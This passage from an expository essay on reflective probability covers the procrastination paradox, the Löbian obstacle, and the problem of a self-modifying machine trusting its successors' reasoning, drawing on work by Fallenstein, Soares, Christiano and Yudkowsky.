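Exactly reflective distributions satisfy the principle for every sentence A. If P(A) is 0, so is the probability of the conjunction. If P(A) is positive, P gives probability 0 to the claim that **P**(⌜A⌝) is 0. L is then the earlier sentence Z, whose probability under P is 0, and the argument fails at step 4. We proved Z outside the theory T, using the fact that P is exactly reflective. T does not have that fact as an axiom and does not prove Z, so Z can have probability 0.

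This escape is less attractive for rational credence. Schechter notes that defenders of reflection principles regard them as something like conceptual truths, which a rational thinker should be free to use in proofs. Even a non-zero probability for the relevant instance is enough to bring back the paradox. Assuming that it is certain that **P** is coherent, P avoids this only by assigning probability 0 to the instance for Z. P therefore satisfies the principle but assigns probability 1 to the claim that it doesn't.

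### Procrastination

A different problem appears when agents act on their trust in one another. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

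In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version of the procrastination paradox, the agent presses the button by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. To prove this, it needs the general premise that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same theory, that premise is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so the agent can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way that ZFC solves the paradox.

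They also report that Christiano's probabilistic system is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. For an exactly reflective P, such an argument takes only a few lines. Suppose idealised agents can consult P, and the agent at time n presses if P gives a later press a probability below 0.9 and otherwise waits. Let B(n) be the sentence "some agent presses at time n or later", where the description of the rule uses **P** in place of P.

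1. Suppose that P(B(n)) is below 0.9 for some n. A press at n + 1 or later is also a press at n or later, so P(B(n + 1)) is below 0.9 too.
2. By exact reflection, P gives probability 1 to the statement that **P**(⌜B(n + 1)⌝) is below 0.9.
3. By the rule, the agent at time n then presses, so P gives B(n) probability 1. This contradicts step 1.

So P gives B(n) a probability of at least 0.9 for every n, and every agent waits. The button is never pressed, even though P assigns a high probability to it being pressed.

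The problem arises in step 2, where reflection turns a fact about P into a certainty about what an agent who relies on P will do. Where the probability of a later press is above 0.9, reflection also makes P assign probability 1, for each ordinary n, to the agent waiting at time n. The predicted press must therefore come at a non-standard time, later than every ordinary n. A similar problem occurs with proofs. In a workshop note, Yudkowsky (2013) presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that in any infinite series of theories where each proves the soundness of the next, all the theories have only non-standard models.

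The expectation test alone doesn't force anyone to procrastinate. For example, P can put weight 9/19 on completions where **P** gives every B(n) probability 0, so every agent presses, and weight 10/19 on completions where **P** gives every B(n) probability 0.9, so nobody does. Then P(B(n)) is 9/19, and the average of **P**(⌜B(n)⌝) is 10/19 × 0.9, which is also 9/19. Real agents who consult P find a probability of about 0.47 and press immediately. They avoid procrastinating here because the distribution is mistaken about its own probabilities. If a distribution that passes the test is also certain of refl and of its own coherence, it is a mixture of exactly reflective rows. Each row gives a later press a probability of at least 0.9, so the agents wait.

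The problem also appears in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, where the agents consult a reflective oracle instead of an exactly reflective distribution. Each agent must press if the oracle assigns a probability below 1 to a later press, and may do anything otherwise. The only consistent answers assign probability 1 to "this agent or a later one presses" at every step, which is compatible with nobody pressing.

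It is not obvious how much this should worry anyone. In the comments on that post, one reader observes that the chain of trust has no base case, and that if the agents know there is a last one, the button gets pressed. Another finds it hard to take infinite decision problems seriously, since so many methods of reasoning fail on them. The argument there for taking the paradox seriously is that people see at once that the button will get pressed only if they press it now, so a formal account of trust that misses this doesn't capture how people reason. Fallenstein suggested requiring that sufficiently late actions make only a small difference to the payoff. That would rule out an agent who doesn't care when the button is pressed, and might allow a proof that the agents choose well.

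### What a machine would need to check its successors

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) would like a machine to be able to infer that a smarter successor's reasoning is sound because it is much like the machine's own, which is sound. The machine can't check each of the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could work them all out, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore needs to rely on a general statement about the successor's reasoning, but an exactly reflective distribution cannot believe such a statement even about itself.

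The distribution from the 2015 theorem believes a general statement about itself, but the statement concerns averages. The procrastination paradox shows that acting on even a true belief of this sort can be dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares require that any solution to the Löbian obstacle not reintroduce the paradox.

They describe two partial solutions for agents that use proofs. One is a descending series of theories, each of which trusts the one below. An agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven rewrites. The other is an infinite series in which each theory trusts the next one up, but only about statements of the form "at every time t, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time t" is an example. This trust supports any number of rewrites. It doesn't extend to "the button will be pressed at some time", which doesn't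 have that form, so the argument for waiting fails.

Logical induction has given the probabilistic approach the computable probabilities that Yudkowsky asked for in 2013, but not the self-modifying agent that uses them. The comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* show what can go wrong when an agent has to make decisions. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below 0.1, so that exact reflection gives it probability 0.1. Suppose an agent can choose between an action that pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and an action that always pays 5. The first action looks better, with an expected payoff of 9.

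But suppose the agent compares payoffs conditional on each action, and P assigns probability 1 to its taking the 5. The gamble then has probability 0, and reflection does not constrain probabilities conditional on an event of probability 0. The agent's estimate of **P** may therefore give G a probability above 0.5 conditional on gambling. This makes the gamble look worth less than 5, so the agent takes the 5, consistent with P. Another commenter had run into similar problems and concluded that the reflection principle is too weak for decisions of this type. Requiring reflection to hold conditional on the gamble as well doesn't work either. Given that it gambles, the agent would know that its probabilities favour the other action, and so it would not be gambling.
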